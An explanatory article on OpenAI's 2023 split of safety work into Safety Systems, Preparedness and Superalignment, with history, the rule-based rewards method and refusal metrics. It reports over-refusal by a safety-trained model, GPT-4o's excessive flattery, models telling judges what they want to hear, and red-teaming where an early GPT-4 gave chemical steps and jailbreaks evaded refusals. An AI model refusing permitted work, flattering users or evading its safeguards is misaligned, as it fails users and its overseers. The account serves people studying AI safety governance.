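# OpenAI's 2023 division of safety work into Safety Systems, Preparedness and Superalignment

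## OpenAI's safety work before the division

In 2023 OpenAI divided its AI safety work among three teams by how far off the dangers were. Safety Systems worked on models already in public use, Preparedness on catastrophic risks from the most capable models under development, and Superalignment on controlling future systems much smarter than people. Before that, the work was shared among several groups formed at different times for different reasons, and some senior researchers had already left because of a quarrel among the company's leaders.

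OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By early 2023, the nonprofit's board had final authority over a company that built AI models and sold access to them, and investors had acknowledged in writing that the mission came before profit. That mission was to make artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match or outdo people at most kinds of work, safe and beneficial to everyone. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, chief executive Sam Altman (2023) said that OpenAI "studies, builds, and deploys" AI.

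A frontier model is one at or beyond the capability of the best existing models. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than humans. Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips, that developers need to train, run and study models. Misuse means a person using a model to cause harm. Misalignment means a model pursuing aims, or behaving in ways, that its developers did not intend, which can happen even when no user means harm. Alignment is the work of getting a model to do what its developers and users intend.

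Two techniques also come up often. Red-teaming is attacking a model on purpose to find out how it fails. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how the rival company Anthropic invited paid workers to coax a model into, for example, helping to plan a bank robbery. In training from human feedback, people judge a model's answers and developers then adjust the model towards the answers people prefer.

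### The departures to Anthropic

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues to start a new project. The project would probably focus less on product development and more on research. It became Anthropic, which they announced in 2021. Amodei had helped lead OpenAI's work on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3.

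Howie Lempel's later list of those who left includes Chris Olah, who headed the team for interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model); Tom Brown, who led the engineering of GPT-3; a member of the technical safety staff; and several people from policy. None of the seven members of Reflection, the team that did most of the other alignment research, left for Anthropic. Four of them were still at OpenAI in the summer of 2022, by which time the company had renamed the team Alignment. Several of Olah's former colleagues also stayed, but most of them moved to other subjects, and interpretability research largely stopped.

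OpenAI's alignment researchers did not leave together, contrary to the common account, but counting departures from one team understates the loss. Many of the people at OpenAI who cared most about safety worked in engineering, policy or general research, and some of those who left were senior enough to have shaped the whole company's work.

Accounts of why they left differ. Amodei told Bloomberg in 2026 that there is no point arguing when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them", Business Today (2026) reported. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) traces the disagreement to how seriously each side took the possibility of AI devastating civilisation. It adds that, given the stakes, Amodei saw Altman's habit of telling people what they wanted to hear as a danger in itself.

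One dispute concerned a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any other safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands that included keeping this "merge-and-assist" clause, according to a New Yorker passage quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*. Kevin Roose's reporting for The Atlantic, which Long Yue (龙玥) summarised in 2026 for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, connects the clause to the talks over Microsoft's $1 billion investment. Amodei wanted Microsoft to have no veto over a future acquisition of OpenAI, because an acquisition was the most likely way for the promise to take effect. Altman told him that Microsoft would not agree. By then Amodei was keeping a record of times he thought Altman had misled him.

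Much of the quarrel was ordinary office politics. A 2026 Wall Street Journal account by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, carried by To Vima, describes years of fighting over credit and authority, much of it between Amodei and Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder whom Amodei wanted kept off the language-model project. Altman once accused Amodei and his sister Daniela, also an OpenAI manager, of plotting against him by encouraging colleagues to complain to the board. They denied it. When Altman came to Amodei's house in late 2020 to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would need to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo dividing AI companies into "market" companies, which do good by selling products, and "public-good" companies, which do safety research and deal with the dangers of AGI. His ideal was 75% public good and 25% market.

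Altman's account is less detailed. In the 2020 announcement he thanked Amodei, looked forward to a collaborative relationship and said that OpenAI's focus on research, "especially in the area of safety", had never been stronger. He recalls accusing the Amodeis only of political behaviour during their confrontation. Years later he told the New Yorker that his "vibes" were a poor match for much of the "traditional A.I.-safety stuff", a remark that The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* also reported.

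Almost all of the detailed testimony dates from years afterwards, when the two men ran competing companies and Anthropic was promoting itself partly on the claim that safety caused the split, so the simpler accounts deserve less weight. The memo is better evidence because Amodei wrote it before Anthropic existed, and it shows a real disagreement about how much of an AI company's effort should go into products.

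OpenAI responded by bringing safety and product work closer together. In the same December announcement, it made Mira Murati senior vice-president of research, product and partnerships, to put "greater focus on the integration of research, product, and safety". The appointment made her responsible for both making the models safe and getting them to customers. Altman called safety a company-wide priority and a key part of her new job.

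### The groups in place by early 2023

Jan Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021, just after the departures, and headed alignment there. He had spent four years at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where he worked on training from human feedback (Filan, 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). By a rough count from inside the company in late summer 2022, about 30 researchers worked on alignment and 15 on policy, compared with 100 on making models more capable.

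The figure of 30 is contestable because it included people who trained deployed models to follow instructions. One outside critic regarded most of that work as product improvement and put the full-time equivalent of OpenAI's safety researchers at about 10. Such work could count as safety or as capability, because a model that does what its user asks is better aligned and also sells better.

Alignment research had a practical side, which dealt with the models customers were using, and a "scalable" side, which dealt with methods that might still work on systems too capable for people to supervise. The two sides worked closely together. Policy research included a governance group that advised OpenAI's leadership on avoiding existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Miles Brundage was OpenAI's best-known figure in policy. He stayed more than six years, according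 to Fortune (2024).

Trust and safety staff and a group called Applied Safety enforced the usage rules for OpenAI's products and watched for abuse by customers. OpenAI classed them as applied staff, on the commercial side of the company, rather than as research staff, and the count of researchers did not include them. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had meanwhile begun to spend half his time on safety.

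### The alignment team's plan

Leike and his colleagues John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu published their strategy in August 2022 in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*. The plan has three parts, and they included the second and third because they expected the first to fail eventually.

The first part was training from human feedback, already OpenAI's main method for its deployed models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues observed that a bigger language model is not automatically better at doing what its user wants, and can be untruthful, toxic or unhelpful. To address this, they had people write examples of good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally,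 they trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

People preferred answers from the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of a model a hundred times larger that had not had this training. The extra training took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. InstructGPT still failed to follow some simple instructions, sometimes produced false statements and did not reliably refuse harmful requests.

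Feedback of this kind works only as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Few people can find every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper, and a model trained to please its judges may learn to tell them what they want to hear. In the second part, therefore, AI helps people judge. The team trained a model to summarise a book chapter by chapter, so that someone who had not read the book could check a summary of the whole. Another model browsed the web and supplied quotations to support its answers. In the most direct test, a model criticised its own summaries, and people who saw the criticisms found 50% more flaws on average. That held even when people had written the flawed summaries and tried to make them look plausible.

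The third and most ambitious part was to build an AI that could do alignment research faster and better than people, so that human researchers could shift to reviewing its work. The team proposed this because it knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI systems became, and thought finding one was probably very hard. The plan assumed that checking alignment research is much easier than producing it. It also assumed that a fairly narrow system with human-level skill in the relevant subjects would be enough, and that such a system would be easier to align than a superintelligence.

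OpenAI acknowledged weaknesses in its plan. The least capable model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless alignment had been solved. An AI assistant with a subtle bias could spread that bias to every judgement it assisted. The plan also gave too little weight to interpretability and to robustness (keeping a model's behaviour reliable under unfamiliar or hostile conditions), and OpenAI said it was "currently underinvested" in both. It had not rebuilt the interpretability work it lost when Olah left twenty months earlier.

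Leike had raised another worry in March 2022, which *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* turned into an objection. Day-to-day alignment research looks a lot like other machine-learning research, so an AI that can do one can probably do the other. By the time it contributes much to safety, it may already be speeding up the development of the systems that need to be made safe.

These arguments reflected a disagreement about how much could be learned from current models about later ones. OpenAI's leaders tended to expect AI to improve gradually, so that they could learn something from each model about the next. Their critics among alignment researchers feared failures that would go unnoticed in testing and appear only once a system was powerful enough for them to matter. If the critics were right, even long experience with InstructGPT and its successors would be a poor guide to such systems.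 OpenAI partly conceded this in its 2022 plan, which said that most lessons from current models might not carry over if there were a sharp discontinuity.

### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the spring of 2023

OpenAI was once far more hesitant to release models. In 2019 it initially held back GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. OpenAI's later document *How we think about safety and alignment* attributes this to an expectation that AGI would arrive in a single jump. On that view, treating weak systems with outsized caution was practice for one decisive moment. OpenAI first released GPT-3 to a list of approved customers. On 30 November 2022, it opened ChatGPT to anyone who signed up.

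The people enforcing OpenAI's usage rules had been supervising developers who built products on its models. They now also had to supervise the general public, including children, who could type whatever they liked. The alignment researchers' main technique had become part of a mass-market product, and the technique's known failings, such as confident falsehoods and unreliable refusals, became common complaints.

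OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, after spending more than six months making the trained model safer. Even so, within a single week at the end of March, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and a number of AI researchers called for a six-month pause on developing models like GPT-4, Italy banned ChatGPT, and someone filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission. *Amidst controversies, OpenAI insists safety is mission critical* (2023) likened the company's response to a game of whack-a-mole. OpenAI published that response on 5 April, hours after President Biden called on AI developers to take responsibility for the safety of their products, as SiliconANGLE's *Amid 'hallucinations,' OpenAI details how it's striving to improve the accuracy* (2023) noted.

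OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) is mostly about products in use. The company argued that testing before release matters but that it can learn only so much in a laboratory, so it releases models gradually, watches how people abuse them and adjusts. It required users to be at least 18, or at least 13 with a parent's approval, and scanned images that users uploaded for known child sexual abuse material. It was trying to remove personal information from its training data where feasible. GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, and 40% more likely to produce factual content. Both figures are relative to GPT-3.5, so they don't show how often GPT-4 still failed.

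OpenAI said little about the further future. It promised to be "increasingly cautious" with more capable models, said some might need more than six months of safety work, and called for regulation so that no developer could cut corners to get ahead. It did not mention catastrophic risk, although its alignment researchers had written eight months earlier that unaligned AGI could pose substantial risks to humanity. It did not name any team as responsible for anything, and the safety work on GPT-4 had taken place "across the organization".

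Trust and safety staff handled misuse of released products, at least once the misuse had begun. But OpenAI did not say in either the 2022 plan or the April statement who was responsible for examining an unfinished model for the ability to help with, say, a biological weapon, or what result would be bad enough to halt work on it. Outside experts gave feedback before a release, and policy researchers thought about extreme risks, but the company described no standing process that connected their work.

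The alignment team, which had a few dozen people at most, was responsible for the control of superhuman systems and for how well the current models behaved. Responsibility for a misaligned model that was neither superhuman nor yet on sale was not clearly assigned to either the research or the applied staff. Murati oversaw all of these groups, and OpenAI said that November that she led the company's "research, product, and safety functions".

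## The division by time horizon and the reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI filled the most distant of these gaps first. It announced Superalignment on 5 July 2023 and Preparedness on 26 October. On 18 December it published the Preparedness Framework, its rules for rating dangerous capabilities and deciding what it may develop or release. An accompanying graphic, reproduced in The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*, showed Safety Systems as a third safety team alongside Superalignment and Preparedness.

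Safety Systems is harder to date because it took over work that OpenAI was already doing. The July announcement mentioned "existing work" on the safety of current models without naming a team for it. The name was in use by mid-August. On the 15th, OpenAI published *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023), which describes using the model to apply moderation rules and help refine them, and Maginative's *OpenAI Proposes Using GPT-4 for Content Moderation* identified Lilian Weng as the company's head of safety systems. In a 26 October update for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) described Safety Systems and Superalignment as existing efforts and Preparedness as new.

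All three names were therefore public before December, but the idea that they formed a sequence was new. It came from the graphic and from what Aleksander Madry, the head of Preparedness, told reporters that week. The 27-page framework does not set out this idea, and mentions Safety Systems and Superalignment only as teams for Preparedness to work with.

### The sorting rule

Safety Systems covered models in public use, Preparedness covered frontier models under development, and Superalignment covered hypothetical superintelligence. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* described Madry's Preparedness team as having a timeframe between those of the other two.

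The time horizon referred to when the AI systems were expected to exist. All three teams were at work in 2023, and Superalignment planned to study many of its problems on existing models. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike wrote that superintelligence could arrive "this decade", and Leike told Filan that the team aimed to solve its alignment by mid-2027. Capability, rather than time, separated Preparedness from Superalignment. OpenAI asked Preparedness to cover models up to "AGI-level capabilities", while Sutskever and Leike said they had chosen the word "superintelligence" over "AGI" to stress a much higher capability level.

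Under this rule, responsibility for a model passes from Preparedness to Safety Systems when the model is released, but OpenAI intended the two teams' work to overlap. It wanted Preparedness to keep watching for misuse of released models, in cooperation with Safety Systems. It described the job of Safety Systems as ensuring that its best models "can be deployed safely", and much of that work has to happen before release.

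The scheme also sorted dangers by kind. In *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, a talk dated nine days before the framework appeared, Madry (2023) placed the same three teams on a spectrum of dangers. Safety Systems, at one end, dealt with bad people exploiting OpenAI's systems, and Superalignment, at the other, dealt with bad AIs doing bad things to people. Preparedness covered the remaining danger, "bad people doing bad things with AI".

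On that account, Safety Systems and Preparedness both dealt with misuse but differed mostly in scale. Preparedness handled catastrophic risk, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defines as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. Safety Systems handled the remaining everyday risks, including harms that can occur without an ill-intentioned user. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a news analysis of the framework, gives protecting users' privacy and preventing false statements as examples of this work.

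Dividing risks by time horizon gives the same result as dividing them by kind only if misalignment does not appear before superintelligence. OpenAI did not quite assume this. On the framework's web page, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023), it promised that Preparedness would work with Superalignment on "emergent misalignment risks". One of the four risk categories that Preparedness tracked, model autonomy (a model's ability to act, acquire resources, replicate or do AI research without human help), also does not fit neatly under "bad people".

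### Why OpenAI wanted each team

OpenAI justified Superalignment with the argument, made by Leike's alignment team in 2022, that human feedback fails once people can no longer judge a model's work. Sutskever and Leike wrote that nobody had a way to steer a superintelligence or stop it "going rogue", and that the result could be human extinction. Superalignment added a four-year deadline, the chief scientist as co-leader and a promised share of compute.

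OpenAI was also open about wanting to recruit. Sutskever and Leike called the problem "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and appealed to researchers who had never worked on alignment. They said the team's work would be in addition to, and would not include, OpenAI's efforts on current models, misuse, disinformation, bias, economic disruption and users' overreliance on AI. Some of the new team came from what the July announcement called "our previous alignment team". That team had worked on both current and later models, and the announcement separated the two kinds of work.

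OpenAI founded Preparedness to work on questions it could not yet answer. In *Frontier risk and preparedness*, the company asked how dangerous frontier systems are when misused, how to monitor and protect against their dangerous capabilities, and what thieves could do with a stolen model. OpenAI also faced outside pressure. It had signed voluntary safety commitments with other leading laboratories in July, and it presented its progress on them as a contribution to the UK summit.

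Madry gave the fullest public account of the team's purpose on 6 December, at one of the US Senate's AI Insight Forums. In his written testimony, *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), he said that AI development was accelerating across the industry and that OpenAI wanted to "double down" on its work on catastrophic risk in response. He said this work should follow three principles. It should rest on facts and science, moving the discussion from hypothetical scenarios to measurements and forecasts. It should be proactive, with safeguards for future systems as well as current ones. It should also weigh AI's benefits together with its risks.

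Madry began his statement with iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for learning from gradual releases. This is a good argument for Safety Systems but a poor one for Preparedness, because a company cannot wait for a catastrophe to learn from it. Madry addressed this problem more directly in his talk, saying that if OpenAI suddenly found a model doing something very bad, it might be too late to act, and someone might by then have a reason to steal the model. He also told his staff that declaring a risk "not real yet" requires strong evidence, and that the field had little science to provide it.

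The framework opens with the same admission, that the scientific study of catastrophic risk had "fallen far short of where we need to be". OpenAI also called the framework's risk levels speculative. The admission, made nine months after the release of GPT-4, is credible because it reflected badly on the company. Outside testers had examined GPT-4 before its release to see whether it could help with weapons and cyberattacks or replicate itself, but OpenAI had lacked a permanent staff to run such tests on every major model and to say in advance which results would matter.

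Of the three teams, OpenAI gave the least justification for Safety Systems. The reasons it gave were the ones in the April statement on safety. Madry's Senate statement listed work on bias, false statements and misuse as other parts of the company's approach but did not name the team.

### Leaders, resources and authority

Madry was a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he directed a centre for deployable machine learning. DIGIT reported that the first two jobs he advertised were for a research engineer and a national security threat researcher. In December his team had four people, including him. He told Axios that he expected it to grow to 15 to 20, about the same size as the other two teams. OpenAI also ran a contest for new ways to misuse its models. It offered up to ten people with the best ideas $25,000 each in credits for using the models, and planned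 to look for recruits among the top entrants.

| | Safety Systems | Preparedness | Superalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | Lilian Weng | Aleksander Madry | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike |
| **Object of work** | Models in public use | Frontier models under development | Hypothetical superintelligence |
| **Main output** | Research and safeguards for deploying models safely | Risk evaluations, forecasts and a monthly report | Research towards an AI able to do alignment research |
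| **Announced resources** | No figure in the 2023 announcements | Four staff, with 15 to 20 planned | 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, over four years |
| **Formal authority under the framework** | Contributes evidence and safeguards | Proposes risk ratings and can request urgent review | Contributes evidence and safeguards |

OpenAI publicly promised compute only to Superalignment, and Fortune (2024) later reported, citing about half a dozen sources, that the team never received the amount promised. Preparedness was the only team with a written role in release decisions, but it did not make them. It sent its reports to an internal Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive or a delegate made the decision, and the board could reverse it.

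*OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* criticized the framework for concentrating on remote, unlikely outcomes while current models were known to be biased and to get facts wrong. It argued that Preparedness should add categories for those problems. The division of work partly answers this criticism, since Safety Systems was responsible for bias and accuracy. But the criticism still has force because the framework set no level of bias or inaccuracy at which OpenAI would hold a model back.

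### One dangerous answer, three teams

Suppose a chatbot tells a user how to make a poisonous gas.

Safety Systems would treat the model giving out the recipe as a product fault. It would want the model to refuse, even though the recipe is also in a library book, and would want to know what wording got around the refusal and whether other people were trying it.

Preparedness would start work before the chatbot went on sale, and would care a great deal whether a library book already offered the same help. Under the framework, the team first tests versions of the model without safeguards, including some specially trained for the misuse in question, to find the worst the model could do. It then tests again with the safeguards in place. One sample test in the framework compares people using a search engine with people using a search engine and a GPT model, to see whether the second group gets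 further towards a weapon. A model that adds nothing to textbooks and search engines is rated "low" risk. Safety Systems could therefore be right to reject an answer that Preparedness rightly considers unimportant.

OpenAI had already run a comparison of this sort on GPT-4. Its testers put questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons both to the model and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, sometimes by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that access to the model was not enough to produce a weapon, and that the main danger was that it could find obscure public information and explain it to a non-expert. Preparedness was meant to collect this kind of evidence.

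The problem Superalignment was meant to address can arise even when the user doesn't want poison. A chemist might ask a system far more capable than any human for a new industrial solvent and receive a compound whose danger no expert can see. Refusals wouldn't help because the request is innocent, and neither would human feedback, because the judges would approve the answer.

A 2023 chatbot that gives a poison recipe to someone who asked about cleaning products is hard to assign to one team. The division by time horizon places the failure with Safety Systems, which handled current models, but it looks more like Superalignment's kind of problem because the user never asked for the recipe.

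### The groups left outside

The graphic left out several groups with safety duties. Security, which Matt Knight headed by May 2024 according to OpenAI, remained responsible for preventing theft. Preparedness could report that a model would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but Security had to choose and install the protections. Policy Research contributed to risk ratings and suggested safeguards. Preparedness was to arrange outside audits with the Trustworthy AI team. The framework describes Policy Research and Trustworthy AI in little more than a phrase each.

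The most surprising omission from the December division is the trust and safety team. Woo and Palazzolo (2024) reported in *OpenAI Overhauls Content Moderation Efforts as Elections Loom* that the team's mandate was to stop OpenAI's models and products from producing disinformation, hate speech and other harmful content. That is very close to the job of Safety Systems. The team also had no permanent leader. OpenAI had spent months looking for one, and appeared to have quietly given up in the weeks after Sam Altman's return as chief executive in November 2023.

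### Whether the three tasks need different solutions

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomed the division when it appeared. He restated it as three tasks in order: make current models behave well, guard against dangers from new frontier models, and prepare for superintelligence. He argued that the methods that work best on an earlier task will probably fail on a later one, though methods that work on a later task will sometimes solve an earlier one too.

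Mowshowitz made this argument in only a few lines and gave no examples. Training from human feedback is one example, since OpenAI relied on it for current models but expected it to fail on superintelligence. If Mowshowitz is right, a company that has only a product-safety team will keep improving methods that won't work on superintelligence.

This argument supports separate research more strongly than separate teams. If methods for the later problem sometimes solve the earlier one, someone has to share them with the team working on the earlier one. Mowshowitz also doubted that any small team could find all of a model's capabilities before release, given that the whole internet would be looking for them afterwards. If he was right, some dangerous capabilities would be discovered only once a model was on sale and had become the responsibility of Safety Systems.

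## Safety Systems and models already in use

OpenAI put Safety Systems in charge of models in public use, but the team did much of its work before release. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety*, an undated job notice, lists evaluations, safeguards, red-teaming and deployment decisions among its tasks. The best-documented early example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released five months before the team's name appeared in public. Some of the team's members had worked on the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits Lilian Weng with work on model safety and refusals, and names Johannes Heidecke, her eventual successor as head of Safety Systems, as a co-leader of that work.

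### From a trained model to a public product

OpenAI began with red-teaming, in which more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk tried to make GPT-4 behave in unsafe ways. When one of them gave an early version the opening of a text that promised a simple home recipe for a dangerous chemical, the model supplied the steps. OpenAI collected extra training data on requests of this kind, and the version it released in March 2023 refused. For GPT-4o, released in May 2024, OpenAI used more than 70 outside experts and turned the weaknesses they found in early versions into tests for later ones (OpenAI, 2024).

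OpenAI then trained the model to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. An early version of GPT-4 refused to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes. The released version said it could not endorse smoking, but suggested duty-free shops.

Training did not make GPT-4 reliable, and users could still find jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals, so OpenAI also needed safeguards outside the model. By October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), automated classifiers were checking text, images and audio in real time, and a router was sending messages that showed acute distress to models better suited to answer them. OpenAI has since trained classifiers that read a model's internal activity and can help interrupt a forbidden answer while the model is producing it (OpenAI, *Research and releases*).

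After releasing a model, OpenAI looked for abuse that these filters had missed. In early 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed that state-backed groups had misused OpenAI's models. Safety Systems worked with other teams, including Integrity, to detect abuse. The programme manager's job included using lessons from past launches to improve safeguards.

OpenAI also publishes a safety report, called a system card, with a model. It describes how the company tested the model, what it did about the faults it found and which faults remain.

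### Leaders, size and subteams

Weng led Safety Systems until she left OpenAI in November 2024. Heidecke, who had joined in 2021 as an AI safety analyst, then ran it until July 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, lists Heidecke's work as model alignment, rule-based rewards and evaluations of dangerous capabilities for Preparedness, although such evaluations were supposed to be another team's speciality.

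There are few figures for the team's size. Aleksander Madry's comparison of the three teams in December 2023 implies that Safety Systems had 15 to 20 people. It had more than 80 by the time Weng left, according to CoinGape's *Lilian Weng Exits OpenAI Adding To a List of Safety Team Departures*. Madry was speaking loosely about a team he did not run, so the growth may be smaller than these figures suggest. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, said in court in spring 2026 that all of OpenAI's safety groups together had about 200 people, according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

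OpenAI's job postings, most of them undated, describe several subteams. Model Safety Research works on making models follow detailed safety rules without becoming less helpful. Safety Reasoning Research develops moderation models. Safety Engineering builds internal tools for turning a policy change into new training data and a retrained model more quickly.

The work of two other subteams extends beyond everyday harms. Model Policy defines safe behaviour and the criteria for testing it, and OpenAI lists catastrophic risk, mental health and teenagers' safety among the team's subjects. Safety Oversight Research studies how people can keep oversight of frontier models as their capabilities grow, which was the central problem of the 2022 alignment plan and then of Superalignment. The boundaries between teams were unclear even to outsiders with good access. Kolter described model policy as separate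 from Safety Systems, while the job notice places it inside.

### Rule-based rewards

The team's best-documented method addresses a weakness in training from human feedback. The people who rate a model's answers need precise instructions, and they use their own judgement when the instructions don't cover a case. In one OpenAI experiment, some raters preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Correcting this can require collecting the ratings again.

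In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues, including Weng and Heidecke, had a model do most of the rating instead. OpenAI had used a simpler version on GPT-4, in which a classifier used a multiple-choice rubric to sort each answer into a category such as "refusal in the desired style". Mu and colleagues broke the rubric into smaller questions because language models answer narrow questions more accurately than broad ones.

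The method starts with written policies that assign each kind of request a type of response. A request for malware should get a brief refusal, a user who mentions wanting to die should get an empathetic one, and a request to classify a hateful text should get an answer. The method then breaks the description of a good response into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "states an inability to comply" and "uses judgemental language".

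A grader model reads the request, the answer and a proposition, and estimates the probability that the proposition is true. These probabilities, along with some that combine several propositions, enter the reward:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

Here $R_{\text{helpful}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on people's judgements of helpfulness. Each $\phi_i$ is one of the grader's probabilities, and $w_i$ is its weight. Suppose one answer to the malware request reads "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" and another refuses but calls the request reprehensible. The helpfulness score does not reliably separate these two refusals, or even rank them above an answer containing the malware. The added terms are meant to rank the polite refusal first, the judgmental one second and the malware last.

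To find the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers to each request, for instance one ideal refusal, two clumsy ones and one with the forbidden content. For every pair in which the rules ranked one answer higher, they penalised the weights by

$$\max(0,\ 1 + R_{\text{worse}} - R_{\text{better}})$$

The penalty falls to zero once the better answer scores at least one point higher than the worse one. Finding the weights took a couple of minutes on a laptop. The chatbot then trained on the total reward in the usual way. People labelled only 518 answers for the whole procedure to check and adjust the grader's instructions.

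For comparison, the researchers trained one model on helpfulness data alone and another with added human safety ratings. Human evaluators judged all three models without knowing which had written each answer.

| Training | Answers free of disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
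| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so a model must do well on both to score highly. It weights harmful answers and needless refusals equally, which is why the model with no safety training outscored the one with human safety ratings. On 790 unsafe prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, the model with human ratings avoided unsafe content 99.8% of the time and the rule-based model 96.0%. However, the model with human ratings refused about one legitimate request in seven.

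The human-feedback model might also have done better with better data. Its first version refused every safe request in the test set, because the comparison data for its reward model had too few examples in which refusing a safe request was ranked low. The researchers added such examples by hand and retrained it. The clearest advantage of rule-based rewards is therefore that they are easier to update. When a policy changes, the developer can rewrite a proposition and check the grader against a few hundred answers, without sending thousands of conversations back to raters.

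The method needs a capable model as its grader. The largest grader judged propositions correctly 93.6% of the time, and the smallest only 43.8%. Mu and colleagues also warned that replacing human judgement with a model's could magnify the model's biases. The method suits only behaviour that someone can describe in simple rules. It would not help a chemist who asks an advanced system for a solvent and receives an unrecognised poison, because no proposition about apologies or refusals would mark that answer as bad.

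### Measuring refusals

In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to disallowed requests and followed the company's policies 29% more often on sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm. In a toxicity test, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

Recent models score so well on tests of this kind that the results no longer separate them. In 2025 OpenAI introduced Production Benchmarks, which use long, less straightforward conversations that resemble real use. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that these two open-weight models came within one or two points of OpenAI's o4-mini on the older test but tended to do significantly better than o4-mini on the new one.

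By the time of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's main measure was the share of "safe completions", the responses and actions that its policies allow. A model can therefore pass by giving a safe, partial answer instead of refusing outright. OpenAI also tested for needless refusals, age-appropriate behaviour with users under 18, and harmful actions by models working as agents. In one jailbreak test, an automated attacker adapts its approach over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt.

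OpenAI reported in an account of Astra's development that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cannot be compared with the 82% from 2023, because OpenAI builds the newer tests around cases that earlier models handled badly and changes its policies and graders over time. OpenAI itself warns against comparing scores across system cards. The cards are good evidence that one model does better than the last on the same test, but they do not show how often ordinary users receive a harmful answer.

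### Influence without a veto

Safety Systems could change how a model behaved, but OpenAI's published rules gave it no formal power to stop a release. Under the 2023 Preparedness Framework, the team supplied evidence and safeguards, while the leadership and the board made the decisions. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards and the leadership approve or reject them. OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in 2023 that the structure had no veto points. He proposed requiring agreement from Preparedness, the advisory group, the leadership and the board, which would still have given Safety Systems no veto.

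Safety Systems had practical influence over releases. The 2023 rules allowed OpenAI to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and the team helped build those safeguards, so a launch could depend on its work. But this also made it the team's job to get models ready for release, and if its staff thought the safeguards were inadequate, they could only try to persuade the people who made the decision.

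Critics feared that deadlines would take priority over safety in such a position. When Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, he said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left a month earlier, told Fortune (2024) that the company had shifted towards commercial work. Leike had led Superalignment, so his complaint is better evidence about the company's priorities than about work inside Safety Systems.

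Days after Leike left, and after hurried tests on GPT-4o, OpenAI promised more time for safety testing before major launches. In July 2026 its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that release cycles had "come down greatly", creating "bigger coordination challenges around safety" than ever, according to a memo WIRED reported.

OpenAI replies with its usual argument for gradual releases, that it learns things from real use that it cannot learn from theory or laboratory tests. Madry credited such releases with much of the company's understanding. The Production Benchmarks support this argument, since OpenAI could not have built them without records of how people use its products. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering also supports it, since users noticed the fault within days of its release. Chen made a related argument that bringing safety staff closer to model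 development would give them an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Stan reported that critics of that change feared safety staff would lose leverage to delay a product.

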